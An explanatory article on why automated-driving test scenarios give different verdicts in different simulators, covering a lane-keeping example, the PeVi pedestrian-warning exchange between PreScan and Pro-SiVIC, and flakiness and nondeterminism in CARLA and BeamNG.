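# Why the same driving test scenario can give different results in different simulators

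## How a driving scenario is run in simulation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drive a vehicle. Here the term also covers driver-assistance functions such as lane keeping. Developers test these systems largely in simulators, which are programs that compute a virtual road, its traffic and the motion of a virtual car. Road testing alone would take too long. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a system would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. By then the company Waymo had reported over 15 billion miles in simulation. These virtual miles count as evidence only if their results hold for the real car, but the same driving software on the same road can pass in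 one simulator and fail in another.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) uses a small example to motivate MultiSim, a method for finding failures that several simulators share. A lane-keeping system has to keep a car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road from start to end. The road is 70 metres long and curves right, left, then right again, with curvatures of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.08 (curvature is one divided by the radius, so a higher number means a tighter bend). The car reaches the end of the road in all three simulators, Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. It stays in its lane throughout in Udacity but leaves it on the way in Donkey and BeamNG.

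Donkey's result matches BeamNG's and differs from Udacity's, even though Donkey and Udacity both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. BeamNG models the car as a soft body that can deform. Sorokin and colleagues do not trace the cause in this case, but they suggest unstable simulation environments, bugs and poor synchronisation as possible causes. They add that testers can rarely debug a simulator themselves.

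### What a scenario fixes in advance

A scenario describes the road, the conditions, the other road users and how they act over time. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) introduced three levels of detail that testers use: functional, logical and concrete. Zhong and colleagues illustrate them with speed. "The car drives fast on a straight road" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario gives the speed as a range, such as 10 to 20 m/s, and a concrete scenario gives every parameter an exact value, such as a speed of 15 m/s.

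*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original definition does not settle whether a concrete scenario is a set of starting conditions or the whole sequence of scenes that follows. The paper therefore separates the description before a run from the trajectory the run produces. It writes the trajectory as Φ(t, S₀), the scene at time t when a set of models Φ starts from the scene S₀. If the models are deterministic, S₀ and Φ together yield exactly one trajectory, but different models can yield a different trajectory from the same S₀. In the 70-metre example, S₀ contains the road and the car's starting position, and Φ contains the driving software and everything the simulator computes. The three runs share the description and the driving software but differ in the rest of Φ.

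### One step of the loop

A simulator advances in small time steps. Sorokin and colleagues ran all three simulators at 20 frames per second, so each frame lasted 0.05 seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves half a metre in that time.

Each step begins with the scenario engine, the program that moves the other road users and keeps the clock. The engine usually sets only the start and goal of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test), and the driving software makes every decision in between, as Autoware does in the *VAST* (2026) testing toolchain. A sensor model then computes what the vehicle's sensors would register from its current position, such as a camera image or a cloud of laser returns. It may add noise and update each sensor at its own rate, as in the simulator that *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes.

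The driving software turns these measurements into a command for steering, throttle and brake. Some systems work in stages, from recognising objects to planning a path, while others use a single neural network that maps an image directly to a steering angle. A model of the vehicle's dynamics then uses the command to compute the vehicle's new position, heading and speed, which are the starting point for the next step. In the racing simulator, the command stays constant for the whole step.

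In symbols, let x(k) be the state at step k, h the sensor model, π the driving software and f the vehicle dynamics. Leaving out the other road users, the whole cycle is

x(k+1) = f( x(k), π( h( x(k) ) ) ).

Timing can also affect the result. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, a page from the documentation of an older release of that open-source simulator, explains that by default the simulation runs as fast as it can and does not wait for the driving software. In synchronous mode, it waits for a ready signal before each step. Without the wait, a car moving at 10 m/s travels one metre on an old command if the software responds 0.1 seconds late. The same page warns against steps longer than 0.1 seconds, because CARLA divides each step into at most six physics substeps of about 0.017 seconds, so in a longer step the physics lags behind simulation time.

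### Why a small difference spreads

Suppose two simulators have identical sensor models, but the car responds slightly more slowly to steering in one of them, so only f differs in the equation. After one step, the two cars are in slightly different positions, so the next images differ. The driving software then receives different inputs and issues different commands, and from then on any part of the two runs can differ. An uncorrected heading error of two degrees would carry a car about 2.4 metres sideways over 70 metres.

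Driving software usually corrects a deviation by steering back towards the lane. The three lane-keeping systems that Sorokin and colleagues studied never failed in any of the simulators on sixteen test roads with curvature up to 0.19, with ten runs per road. But correction has limits, particularly for learned systems. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, notes that the errors of a system trained to copy human drivers compound once it enters situations the humans were never in. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, call this a "snowball effect", though they offer it as a possible explanation and do not test it directly.

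The loop makes this possible, but not every simulated test has one. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, define closed-loop testing as testing in a virtual environment that takes the tested system's actions into account. An open-loop environment, such as a recording of traffic, does not take them into account. *Cam2Sim* (2026), a tool that rebuilds recorded drives in CARLA, can either make the car follow the recorded path frame by frame (open loop) or let a neural network steer it from the camera images (closed loop).

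Good open-loop results may be a poor predictor of closed-loop results. Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between how far a system's planned path was from a human driver's and its closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). The system with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score that takes account of collisions and progress correlated much better (0.90 across eight systems), but it still put some of them in the wrong order. Part of the remaining difference may come from the simulator itself, since *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists controller details and simulator dynamics among the things that affect closed-loop results. Two simulators with nearly identical images can therefore still give different verdicts.

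### From a trajectory to a verdict

A fixed rule, called the oracle, assigns each run a verdict of pass or fail. For lane keeping, Sorokin and colleagues measure the cross-track error, the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane. In their experiments, a run fails if the largest error exceeds 2.2 metres, and the simulation stops if the error exceeds 3 metres.

A pass/fail threshold discards much of the information in a result. An error of 2.1 metres passes and one of 2.3 metres fails, although the two trajectories are nearly the same, while errors of 0.1 and 2.1 metres both pass. Anyone comparing simulators therefore needs the size of the error as well as the verdict.

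A common measure in tests with other road users is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current velocities. When one follows the other in a straight line, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead has a TTC of two seconds. If the gap is not closing, TTC has no finite value. If a test sets a minimum TTC, a run can fail without a collision.

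Fidelity is a property of the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, defines it as how accurately a model represents selected properties of its reference system. A simulator can render convincing images and still have a crude tyre model, so calling it "high fidelity" means little without naming the property.

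Testers usually use a program to generate at least some of their scenarios. In search-based testing, the program repeatedly adjusts the scenarios' parameters to bring the car closer to failure, using a numerical score called the fitness function as a guide. For lane keeping, the score can be the cross-track error, and each road is a list of segment angles and lengths. The program runs a random set of roads and selects those that brought the car closest to failure. It then makes new roads by swapping the tail ends of two old ones or changing a single angle, and repeats until the allotted time runs out.

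NSGA-II is a widely used evolutionary algorithm for searches with several scores. It ranks one candidate above another if the first is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Among candidates of equal rank, it favours those least similar to the others. The result is a set of candidates with different trade-offs between the scores. Any search algorithm evaluates the driving system only through the simulator it runs in, so it can find failures caused by that simulator's peculiarities as readily as real faults in the driving system.

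### How much of the car is real

Simulated tests also differ in how much of the real system they include. The usual names for these test levels, from least to most physical, are as follows.

| Test level | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; even the driving logic is a model | Road, traffic, sensors and vehicle |
| Software in the loop | The driving software, on general-purpose computers | Everything else, including the car's own electronics |
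| Hardware in the loop | A physical subsystem, such as the control unit, with its final software | Its surroundings, typically including sensor signals and vehicle motion |
| Vehicle in the loop | A complete vehicle, on a test bed or a test track | Some or all of its surroundings, often including sensor signals |
| Mixed reality | The vehicle and its physical surroundings | Added road users or other stimuli |
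| Physical test | Vehicle, sensors and road | Nothing, though dummies may stand in for people and cars |

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that these labels do not determine which components are real. They propose stating separately whether each of six components is real: the scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the control unit with its software. For example, two of the systems they reviewed, Sim-on-Wheels and AD-VILS, both combine a real vehicle with virtual traffic, but Sim-on-Wheels uses the vehicle's real sensors, while AD-VILS supplies simulated sensor inputs to the driving software. A fault in a real camera could therefore affect the result in Sim-on-Wheels but not in AD-VILS.

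### Four comparisons that are easily confused

People who say that simulation results disagree may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

If a tester repeats a run in the same simulator with identical inputs and the verdict changes, that points to something uncontrolled in the set-up, such as timing. Such a test is called flaky. Lambertenghi and colleagues state that flakiness makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure, but is not itself that gap.

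The simulator gap is the difference in results when the same scenario and driving system are run in two simulators. The simulators use different models, but each is also flaky, so one run in each is not enough to measure the gap. If a scenario fails at random in 30% of runs in both simulators, one run in each will give different verdicts 42% of the time because of flakiness alone.

Moving from one test level to another replaces part of the simulation with the real component. This adds the component's physical behaviour and often a timing constraint, because a physical control unit runs in real time and the simulation has to keep pace with it. Both tests may still rely partly on simulation, so agreement between a software test and a hardware test does not show that either matches what happens on the road.

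Measuring the reality gap requires comparing the simulated test with the corresponding physical test. A failure that occurs in simulation but not in the real vehicle is a false alarm, and a real failure that the simulation does not show is a missed failure. The physical test also needs checking, because some studies use small-scale cars, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that results from these cars do not automatically transfer to full-size vehicles.

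Sorokin and colleagues used the 70-metre road to compare simulators. They show one trajectory for each simulator, and no physical car drove the road. The car failed in both Donkey and BeamNG, but that majority does not establish whether those failures are false alarms or the pass in Udacity is a missed failure.

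## One pedestrian-warning system tested in two commercial simulators

One trajectory per simulator on a single road cannot show how often simulators give different results. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) studied this using 800 scenarios, one driver-assistance function and two commercial simulators, PreScan from TASS/Siemens and Pro-SiVIC from ESI. They generated half the scenarios in each simulator, then ran every scenario in the other. They published the refereed version at a software-testing conference in April 2021.

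PeVi is a camera-based system that warns drivers about people or animals ahead, particularly in poor visibility. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of PeVi in PreScan that found potential errors experts had missed in manual testing. Borg and colleagues moved that experiment to Pro-SiVIC during a two-month research visit, without changing PeVi.

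### The system and the scene

PeVi monitors a rectangle in front of the car, called the acute warning area. In the 2016 study, its length ranged from 60 to 168 metres, depending on the car's speed. Detection takes two stages. First, a sensor component reports the position, speed and TTC of objects in or near the rectangle. If an object is inside the rectangle or within 0.2 metres of its edge, and its TTC is below a threshold, PeVi passes its position to a vision component, which checks whether the object is a pedestrian. PeVi warns the driver only if it is. A difference between simulators can prevent the warning at either stage, because the sensor model may report nothing or the vision component may not recognise the rendered figure as a person.

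In the deliberately simple scene, a car drives along a straight street and one pedestrian crosses from the right. The team removed the buildings and the pedestrian's shadow from the PreScan scene, then built a matching scene in Pro-SiVIC from a ready-made stretch of road, with similar sky and lighting. Some differences remained. The default pedestrian is a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, and they wear different clothes and move their arms differently as they run. In Pro-SiVIC, mountains hide the horizon and the road has a narrow dirt shoulder.

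Five numbers define a scenario:

- the car's speed (1 to 25 m/s)
- the pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car (20 to 85 metres)
- the pedestrian's starting distance to the side (2 to 15 metres)
- the direction in which the pedestrian moves (40 to 160 degrees)
- the pedestrian's speed (1 to 5 m/s)

PeVi warns but never brakes, so its output doesn't affect the car's motion. Unlike in the lane-keeping example, any disagreement between the simulators was not caused by errors building up through the driving software.

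### Four hundred critical scenarios from each simulator

The team used NSGA-II to search for dangerous scenarios by minimising three scores: the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the smallest distance between the warning area and the pedestrian, and the smallest time to collision (TTC). Each search ran for 150 minutes and returned ten scenarios, so 40 searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios per simulator.

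A scenario is critical if it ends in a collision or a near miss (a distance of at most 1 metre or a time to collision of at most 0.5 seconds). It is a safety violation if it is critical and PeVi fails to detect the pedestrian. A collision that follows a detection is therefore not a violation, even if the warning comes too late for the driver to react. Borg and colleagues note that the time between detection and collision matters, but the definition of a violation does not include it.

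All 800 scenarios were critical in the simulator that produced them. PreScan's set contained 229 safety violations and Pro-SiVIC's contained 236. The searches also did about equally well on hypervolume, a standard measure of the quality of a set of solutions judged on several scores. Collisions differed somewhat more, with 396 in PreScan and 345 in Pro-SiVIC. A tester who compared only the violation totals could easily have concluded that the simulators were interchangeable.

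### What happened when the simulators swapped scenarios

The exchange gave a very different picture. In the table, "detected" means that the scenario was critical and PeVi detected the pedestrian.

| Result in the original simulator → result in the other | PreScan scenarios run in Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC scenarios run in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Violation → violation | 78 | 212 |
| Violation → detected | 45 | 0 |
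| Violation → no longer critical | 106 | 24 |
| Detected → violation | 38 | 0 |
| Detected → detected | 114 | 64 |
| Detected → no longer critical | 19 | 100 |
| **Verdict changed** | **189 of 400 (47%)** | **24 of 400 (6%)** |

Only about a third of PreScan's violations remained violations in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of Pro-SiVIC's remained so in PreScan. A team that had transferred tests in only one direction would have reported a disagreement rate of either 47% or 6%, depending on the direction.

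The asymmetry lies in which scenarios stopped being critical, since the totals were almost equal, with 125 from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC and 124 in the other direction. Most of the 125 had been violations in PreScan, so their verdicts changed from fail to pass. In Pro-SiVIC, most of the 124 had already passed because PeVi had detected the pedestrian, so their verdicts stayed the same in PreScan even though the car and the pedestrian were further apart in distance or time. The verdicts therefore did not reflect 100 such changes.

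The remaining differences were in detection. PeVi's detection changed in 83 of the 275 PreScan scenarios that stayed critical in Pro-SiVIC, starting to work in 45 and stopping in 38. It changed in none of the 276 Pro-SiVIC scenarios that stayed critical in PreScan. Borg and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how the simulators move the pedestrian, their sensor libraries and PeVi's own implementation, but they do not isolate one. The two searches may have settled in different regions of the input space, and detection may depend on the simulator only in the region where the PreScan search settled. Testing this would require running the same scenarios in both simulators, with the scenarios chosen independently of either.

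### Why neither figure is a general disagreement rate

Each set contains only scenarios that a search selected for being critical in one simulator, so in the other simulator they can only stay critical or stop being critical. PreScan's set leaves out scenarios that are harmless in PreScan but dangerous in Pro-SiVIC. It also leaves out scenarios that are harmless in both, which would make up most of an ordinary drive.

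Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios include ten that are critical in simulator A and ten that are critical in simulator B, with seven critical in both. Three of A's ten critical scenarios, or 30%, would not be critical in B, which is close to the 31% in the PeVi exchange. Yet the two simulators would agree on 994 of the 1,000 scenarios, because the 30% covers only the scenarios that are critical in A. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the related point that scenarios selected to expose failures do not directly show how often those failures would occur in operation.

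Selection also raises each simulator's violation count on its own set, because a search may keep some scenarios whose extreme scores come from peculiarities that the other simulator does not share. PreScan's set fits this pattern, with 229 violations in PreScan and 116 in Pro-SiVIC. The difference is much smaller for Pro-SiVIC's set, with 236 violations in Pro-SiVIC and 212 in PreScan.

The 400 scenarios in each set come from 40 searches, ten from each. The ten scenarios from one search descend from the same starting population, so they are not independent, and the percentages are less certain than they would be with 400 independent scenarios.

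### Two different explanations of the failures

Testers also want to know under what conditions a system fails, so that engineers can fix it. Borg and colleagues trained a decision tree on each set of 400 scenarios. Each tree splits the scenarios by thresholds on their inputs, such as "car faster than 19 m/s", until each group contains mostly failures or mostly passes.

The two trees linked violations to different conditions. In PreScan, the main condition was the car's speed, with 181 of the 229 violations occurring above 18.9 m/s (68 km/h). In Pro-SiVIC, most violations combined a walking direction of at least 100.5 degrees with a pedestrian speed of at least 1.17 m/s. The slowest pedestrian in the experiment moved at 1 m/s, so the pedestrian-speed condition excluded very little and the Pro-SiVIC result was mainly about direction. An engineer with results from only one simulator would probably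 have looked first at fast driving if it was PreScan, and at pedestrians approaching from certain angles if it was Pro-SiVIC.

The only finding the two sets shared was that PeVi does badly at high speed. In both sets, every scenario in which the car travelled at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or more was a violation.

In the exchange, however, PreScan reproduced 212 of the 236 violations found in Pro-SiVIC, so the conditions that the Pro-SiVIC tree picked out mostly led to violations in PreScan too. PreScan's own tree probably missed those conditions because its search had not concentrated on that region, so the trees differ more here than the simulators do.

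The shared finding about speed is also weaker than it looks. Only 78 of PreScan's violations were also violations in Pro-SiVIC, so at least 103 of the 181 high-speed ones were not. More than half of those must have stopped being critical, because only 45 violations in the whole set became detections. Both searches linked high speed to missed pedestrians, but the simulators often differed on whether a particular fast car would come close to one.

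### Which measures transferred

Borg and colleagues also compared the three scores directly. For each scenario they took the absolute difference between its scores in the two simulators.

| Score | Size of difference counted | Pro-SiVIC scenarios run in PreScan | PreScan scenarios run in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the warning area | About 1 metre or more | 13% | 12% |
| Distance to the car | 5 metres or more (first direction), 4 metres or more (second) | 15% | 15.5% |
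| TTC | About 3.5 seconds or more | 49% | 29.5% |

The distance to the warning area transferred best between the simulators, and TTC transferred worst. According to the paper, this is because the two distances depend largely on the simulators' physics, while TTC comes from their sensor models, which are more likely to vary between products.

PeVi records a default TTC of 4 seconds whenever the sensor does not detect the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away throughout. If one simulator gives a TTC of 0.3 seconds and the sensor in the other does not detect the pedestrian, the recorded difference is 3.7 seconds, even though the 4 seconds was never measured. This explains why the differences fall into two clusters. In one direction, 39% of scenarios differed by at most 0.5 seconds and 49% by more than 3.5, and only 12% fell in between. The score mainly reflected whether the sensor had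 detected a nearby pedestrian. When both sensors detected one, the two simulators may have agreed fairly well.

The warning-area score may also agree well between the two simulators because it is insensitive to differences in the encounter. The rectangular area is at least 60 metres long, and the pedestrian starts 20 to 85 metres ahead of the car and walks towards its path, so many pedestrians will enter the area in both simulators. If the distance counts as zero once they are inside, the simulators will agree on those scenarios even if the encounters differ. Such a score would be a poor guide to how close the car came to hitting someone.

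The differences in distance to the car are harder to explain. If the car and the pedestrian move at constant speeds, as they did in the 2016 study, the smallest distance between them follows from the five inputs by simple geometry, so two simulators should agree closely on it. In 59 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios, the simulators differed by 5 metres or more. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 5 metres in a quarter of a second, so a small difference in how quickly the car or the pedestrian reaches the set speed could cause this. An error in converting positions between the two scenes could also cause it. The published comparison does not distinguish between these possibilities.

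### Could the set-up explain the disagreement?

Some of the disagreement could come from how the team connected PeVi to the simulators. PreScan and PeVi both run in Simulink, a modelling program, and share variables in the same workspace, so they stay synchronized. Pro-SiVIC instead broadcasts a message every 40 milliseconds without waiting for PeVi to read it. Simulink ran too slowly to read every message, and PeVi missed about 20% of them. At the top speed of 25 m/s, the car moves 1 metre between messages and 2 metres when one is missing. Because the near-miss limit is 1 metre, losing a message could mean missing the closest moment of the encounter.

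To counter the message loss, the team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent value of each score. They report that the loss did not affect the results after this step. The exchange offers some support for this, because messages went missing whenever Pro-SiVIC ran, yet detection changed only for scenarios that PreScan had generated. If message loss alone caused the changes, it would have to have affected only one of the two sets of scenarios. But using the most frequent value also discards the variation among the 20 runs, which could help show whether some of the changed verdicts would have changed on a rerun in the same simulator.

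The two simulators ran on different computers because the vendors had licensed them to different organisations. PreScan ran on a laptop and Pro-SiVIC on a desktop with a separate graphics card. Borg and colleagues consider this unimportant because they did not compare computing speed. That is reasonable for the exchange, where every scenario ran to its end, but less so for the searches, where a faster computer could try more scenarios within the fixed 150 minutes. Computing speed may also have affected how many messages PeVi missed.

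The team configured the sensor models as similarly as it could, but it could not control the camera optics built into each product or how strongly a simulated pedestrian reflects radar. These differences come with the choice of commercial simulator, so they are part of the simulator gap that the study set out to measure. However, they prevent the study from attributing the gap to a particular model.

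The experiment also had no physical test to show which simulator was right. It covered only one warning system, one straight road and one pair of simulators, in versions from 2018 and 2019. Because disagreement was common in such a simple scene, the authors expect it to persist in more complex ones, but they do not claim that its size would be the same with other simulators.

### Later comparisons and the two recommendations

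No later study seems to have repeated the PeVi exchange. Singh, Midlam-Mohler and Tulpule (2021), in *Simulation Based Virtual Testing for Safety of ADAS Algorithms*, built driver-assistance scenarios in two simulators and likewise warned that differences between the tools can make results differ. They argue that testers have to understand each simulator's methods and assumptions before treating a result as valid. The international standards body ISO (2024) has since published a specification for assessing pre-crash safety technology in simulation, which aims to make results comparable among tools.

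The closest recent numbers come from *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), which compared a simple simulator with a detailed one on 592 scenarios. The scenarios came from a combination of random sampling and search, and included many ordinary passes. The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, fewer than one in ten failed in both. More easy scenarios in the sample would have raised the overall agreement rate.

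The first of Borg and colleagues' two recommendations is that testers should not rely on a single simulator and should base their analysis mainly on results that hold in several. They describe PreScan as concentrating on physics and mechanics and Pro-SiVIC as concentrating on sensors, so each may reveal things the other misses. They add that it would be too optimistic to expect a system's performance to carry over to the real world if it does not carry over to a second simulator. Applied to PreScan's set of violations, this advice would give priority to 78 and set aside 151. In 45 of those 151, the encounter stayed critical and only the detection changed, and some of these could be real weaknesses in PeVi.

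The second recommendation is to guide searches with scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internals, especially its sensor models. The authors expect that dropping TTC and keeping the two distances would give more consistent results, but they did not run that search. The drawback is that systems like PeVi use the sensor's TTC to decide whether to look for a pedestrian at all, and a search without that score would have less to guide it towards faults in this step.

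## The view that disagreement begins with runs that do not repeat

Many simulated tests are flaky, meaning that repeated runs of the same test in the same simulator can give different results. Borg and colleagues advise relying on results that hold in several simulators, but this assumes that each result is repeatable in the simulator that produced it, which is often false. One response is to first measure how often each simulator's results vary across repeated runs, and to treat only the disagreement between simulators beyond that level as a simulator gap.

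### How much disagreement chance alone produces

Suppose a scenario fails with probability p each time it runs in one simulator, independently of the other runs. Two runs give different verdicts when exactly one of them fails, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 18% for p = 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5.

Searching for failures makes the problem worse. A search often keeps a scenario because it failed in a single run. If the scenario's failure probability is 0.1, the next run will pass nine times out of ten. A tester who reruns such scenarios in a second simulator will see disagreement on 90% of them, even if the two simulators are identical.

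Repeating a scenario in each simulator gives a baseline for how often verdicts differ without a change of simulator. If the scenario fails with probability p in simulator A and q in simulator B, one run in each gives different verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same simulator differ with probability 2p(1 − p) in A and 2q(1 − q) in B. Subtracting the average of these two rates from the rate between simulators leaves (p − q)². With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the mismatch rate is 50% between simulators and averages 34% within them, so only the remaining 16 percentage points come from a difference between the simulators. The 47% and 6% in the PeVi exchange have no such baseline.

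A rare failure is unlikely to appear in a handful of runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1, ten runs produce no failures 35% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 29 runs. At p = 0.01, it takes 299.

### Why identical inputs can produce different runs

Many driving simulators are built on game engines, which are designed more for speed and smooth graphics than for exact repetition. CARLA, for example, uses Unreal Engine. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews how such an engine can produce different results from the same inputs.

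A game engine repeatedly reads the inputs, updates the physics of the virtual world, sometimes several times, and draws the next image. To keep pace with real time, many games use a variable time step, in which the time taken by the last frame sets the length of the next physics step. A busy computer takes longer over a frame, so the next step covers more simulated time. At 10 m/s, a step of 0.06 seconds instead of 0.05 moves the car 10 centimetres further, so two runs check for contact at different positions. With a fixed time step, every step covers the same simulated time, however long the computer takes to calculate it.

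Even with a fixed time step, the order of work within each step can vary. The engine splits its work into threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time, and the operating system assigns them to processor cores. When two threads have equal priority, either may go first. Graphics processors (GPUs) spread a calculation over many cores, which generally finish in no guaranteed order. If one thread reads a car's position while another is updating it, the value it reads depends on which thread accesses the position first.

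Rounding alone does not make runs differ, although people often blame it. Chance and colleagues point out that the same program makes the same rounding errors every time if the hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same. Rounding matters when thread scheduling or a GPU changes that order. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its last digit. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The closed loop can then amplify such a difference.

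Some randomness is deliberate. A lidar model may drop weak returns at random, as a real sensor would, and simulated drivers may choose their actions from a probability distribution. A fixed random seed makes this kind of variation repeatable, but it has no effect on the order in which threads run.

### Scripted cars that drift in CARLA

Chance and colleagues then measured the variation in CARLA. They staged six scenes at a T-junction and repeated each 1,000 times, in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints 10 centimetres apart, with no driving system involved, so in a repeatable simulator they would have traced the same paths every time. The team also ran other programs to load the processor and GPU, up to 95%.

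For each moment in a scene, the team calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across repeated runs and reported the largest value. It set a tolerance of 1 centimetre because a much looser one could not distinguish a collision from a near miss.

| Scene | Largest deviation in all runs | Largest deviation before any collision, at 75% load or less |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
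| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Because the 59 centimetres is a standard deviation, at least one run was that far or further from the average path. Collisions had the largest effect. In the scene where a car hit a pedestrian, the second car's path also began to vary about five seconds later, although that car was not involved in the collision. CARLA met the tolerance in every scene only when the load stayed at 75% or less and the team discarded everything after the first collision.

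The usual remedies did not remove the variation. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced it at 75% load, and tying the simulator to a single processor core improved the result by only 2%. In an earlier trial, Unreal Engine's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

Large deviations can also be rare. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who makes only 100 runs has about a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation. The team therefore reports the largest deviation, not the average.

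The 75% limit applies to one computer and an old release of CARLA, and Chance and colleagues warn that it may not hold elsewhere. They offer a five-stage method for finding the equivalent limits on another system:

1. Choose scenes that include every type of road user, some with collisions and some without, and set a tolerance that suits the purpose of the tests.
2. Fix the time step, the random seeds, the map that pedestrians use to find their way and the software versions, and run the simulator in synchronous mode.
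3. Check the computer's memory for errors, close programs that are not needed, and vary the processor and GPU load in a controlled way.
4. Repeat each scene, increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time until the largest deviation is unlikely to rise above the tolerance.
5. Identify the conditions under which the largest deviation stays within the tolerance, and restrict testing to them.

A tolerance set with scripted cars may be too loose once a driving system controls the car, because a small shift in a camera image can change the system's next command. Chance and colleagues recommend testing the driving system as a separate source of variation.

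### From varying positions to changing verdicts

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often verdicts change when a driving system is in control. They used two simulators in five set-ups. CARLA ran with its built-in autopilot, with Pylot (several neural networks feeding a conventional controller) and with Transfuser (a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands). BeamNG ran with its built-in autopilot in two settings, a small town with traffic and an empty single-lane road from a competition for testing tools.

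The team generated 1,000 random scenarios for each set-up, or 100 for the slow Transfuser, and ran each scenario ten times in synchronous mode, fixing the random seeds it could control. A scenario is "hard flaky" if some of its ten runs pass and others fail. The table gives the share of hard flaky scenarios for each requirement.

| Set-up | Staying in lane | Distance from other vehicles | Distance from static objects | Reaching the destination |
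|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, town | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty road | 1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The two BeamNG rows share a simulator and an autopilot, yet the lane-keeping rate is 67% in one and 1% in the other. The lane scores differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the traffic and the more complex map. A flakiness rate therefore applies to a whole set-up, so a tester cannot use one figure as the baseline for a simulator. Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but their evidence is weak because each simulator ran with its own autopilot, and the autopilots may account for the difference.

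The team did not trace the causes of the variation. Pylot's and Transfuser's networks showed none when the team checked them on their own, so it probably came from the simulators or their connection to the driving software. For instance, camera images may reach the software at slightly different moments, and both simulators add random noise to each image.

A scenario is "soft flaky" if its numerical score varies between runs, whether or not the verdict changes. Amini and colleagues measure this variation as the highest score minus the lowest, and count it as noticeable if it exceeds 5% of the largest variation for that score in the same set-up. This relative threshold makes the rates hard to interpret. For example, 98 of Transfuser's 100 scenarios varied noticeably in the score for reaching the destination, but that score ranged over only 0.08 in total and no verdict changed.

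### Whether a flaky failure is a real failure

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios from CARLA to see whether the failures were glitches that testers could discard. Only one showed something physically impossible, with the streets vanishing from under the car. In some of the others the car behaved erratically, for example by spinning round. The largest group showed ordinary driving with small differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. The researchers argue that testers should investigate all the scenarios except the impossible one.

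In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of their lane-keeping tests in BeamNG were flaky and excluded them from the results, according to Amini and colleagues. Excluding flaky tests may be reasonable when comparing methods for choosing tests, but a safety assessment that did so could miss real failures.

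Flakiness also changes how many failures a search finds. Amini and colleagues compared two random searches of 1,000 candidate scenarios each, one that ran each candidate once and one that ran it ten times and kept the worst score. With Pylot, the number of scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle rose from 19 to 66. With BeamNG's autopilot, lane-keeping failures rose from 240 to 669.

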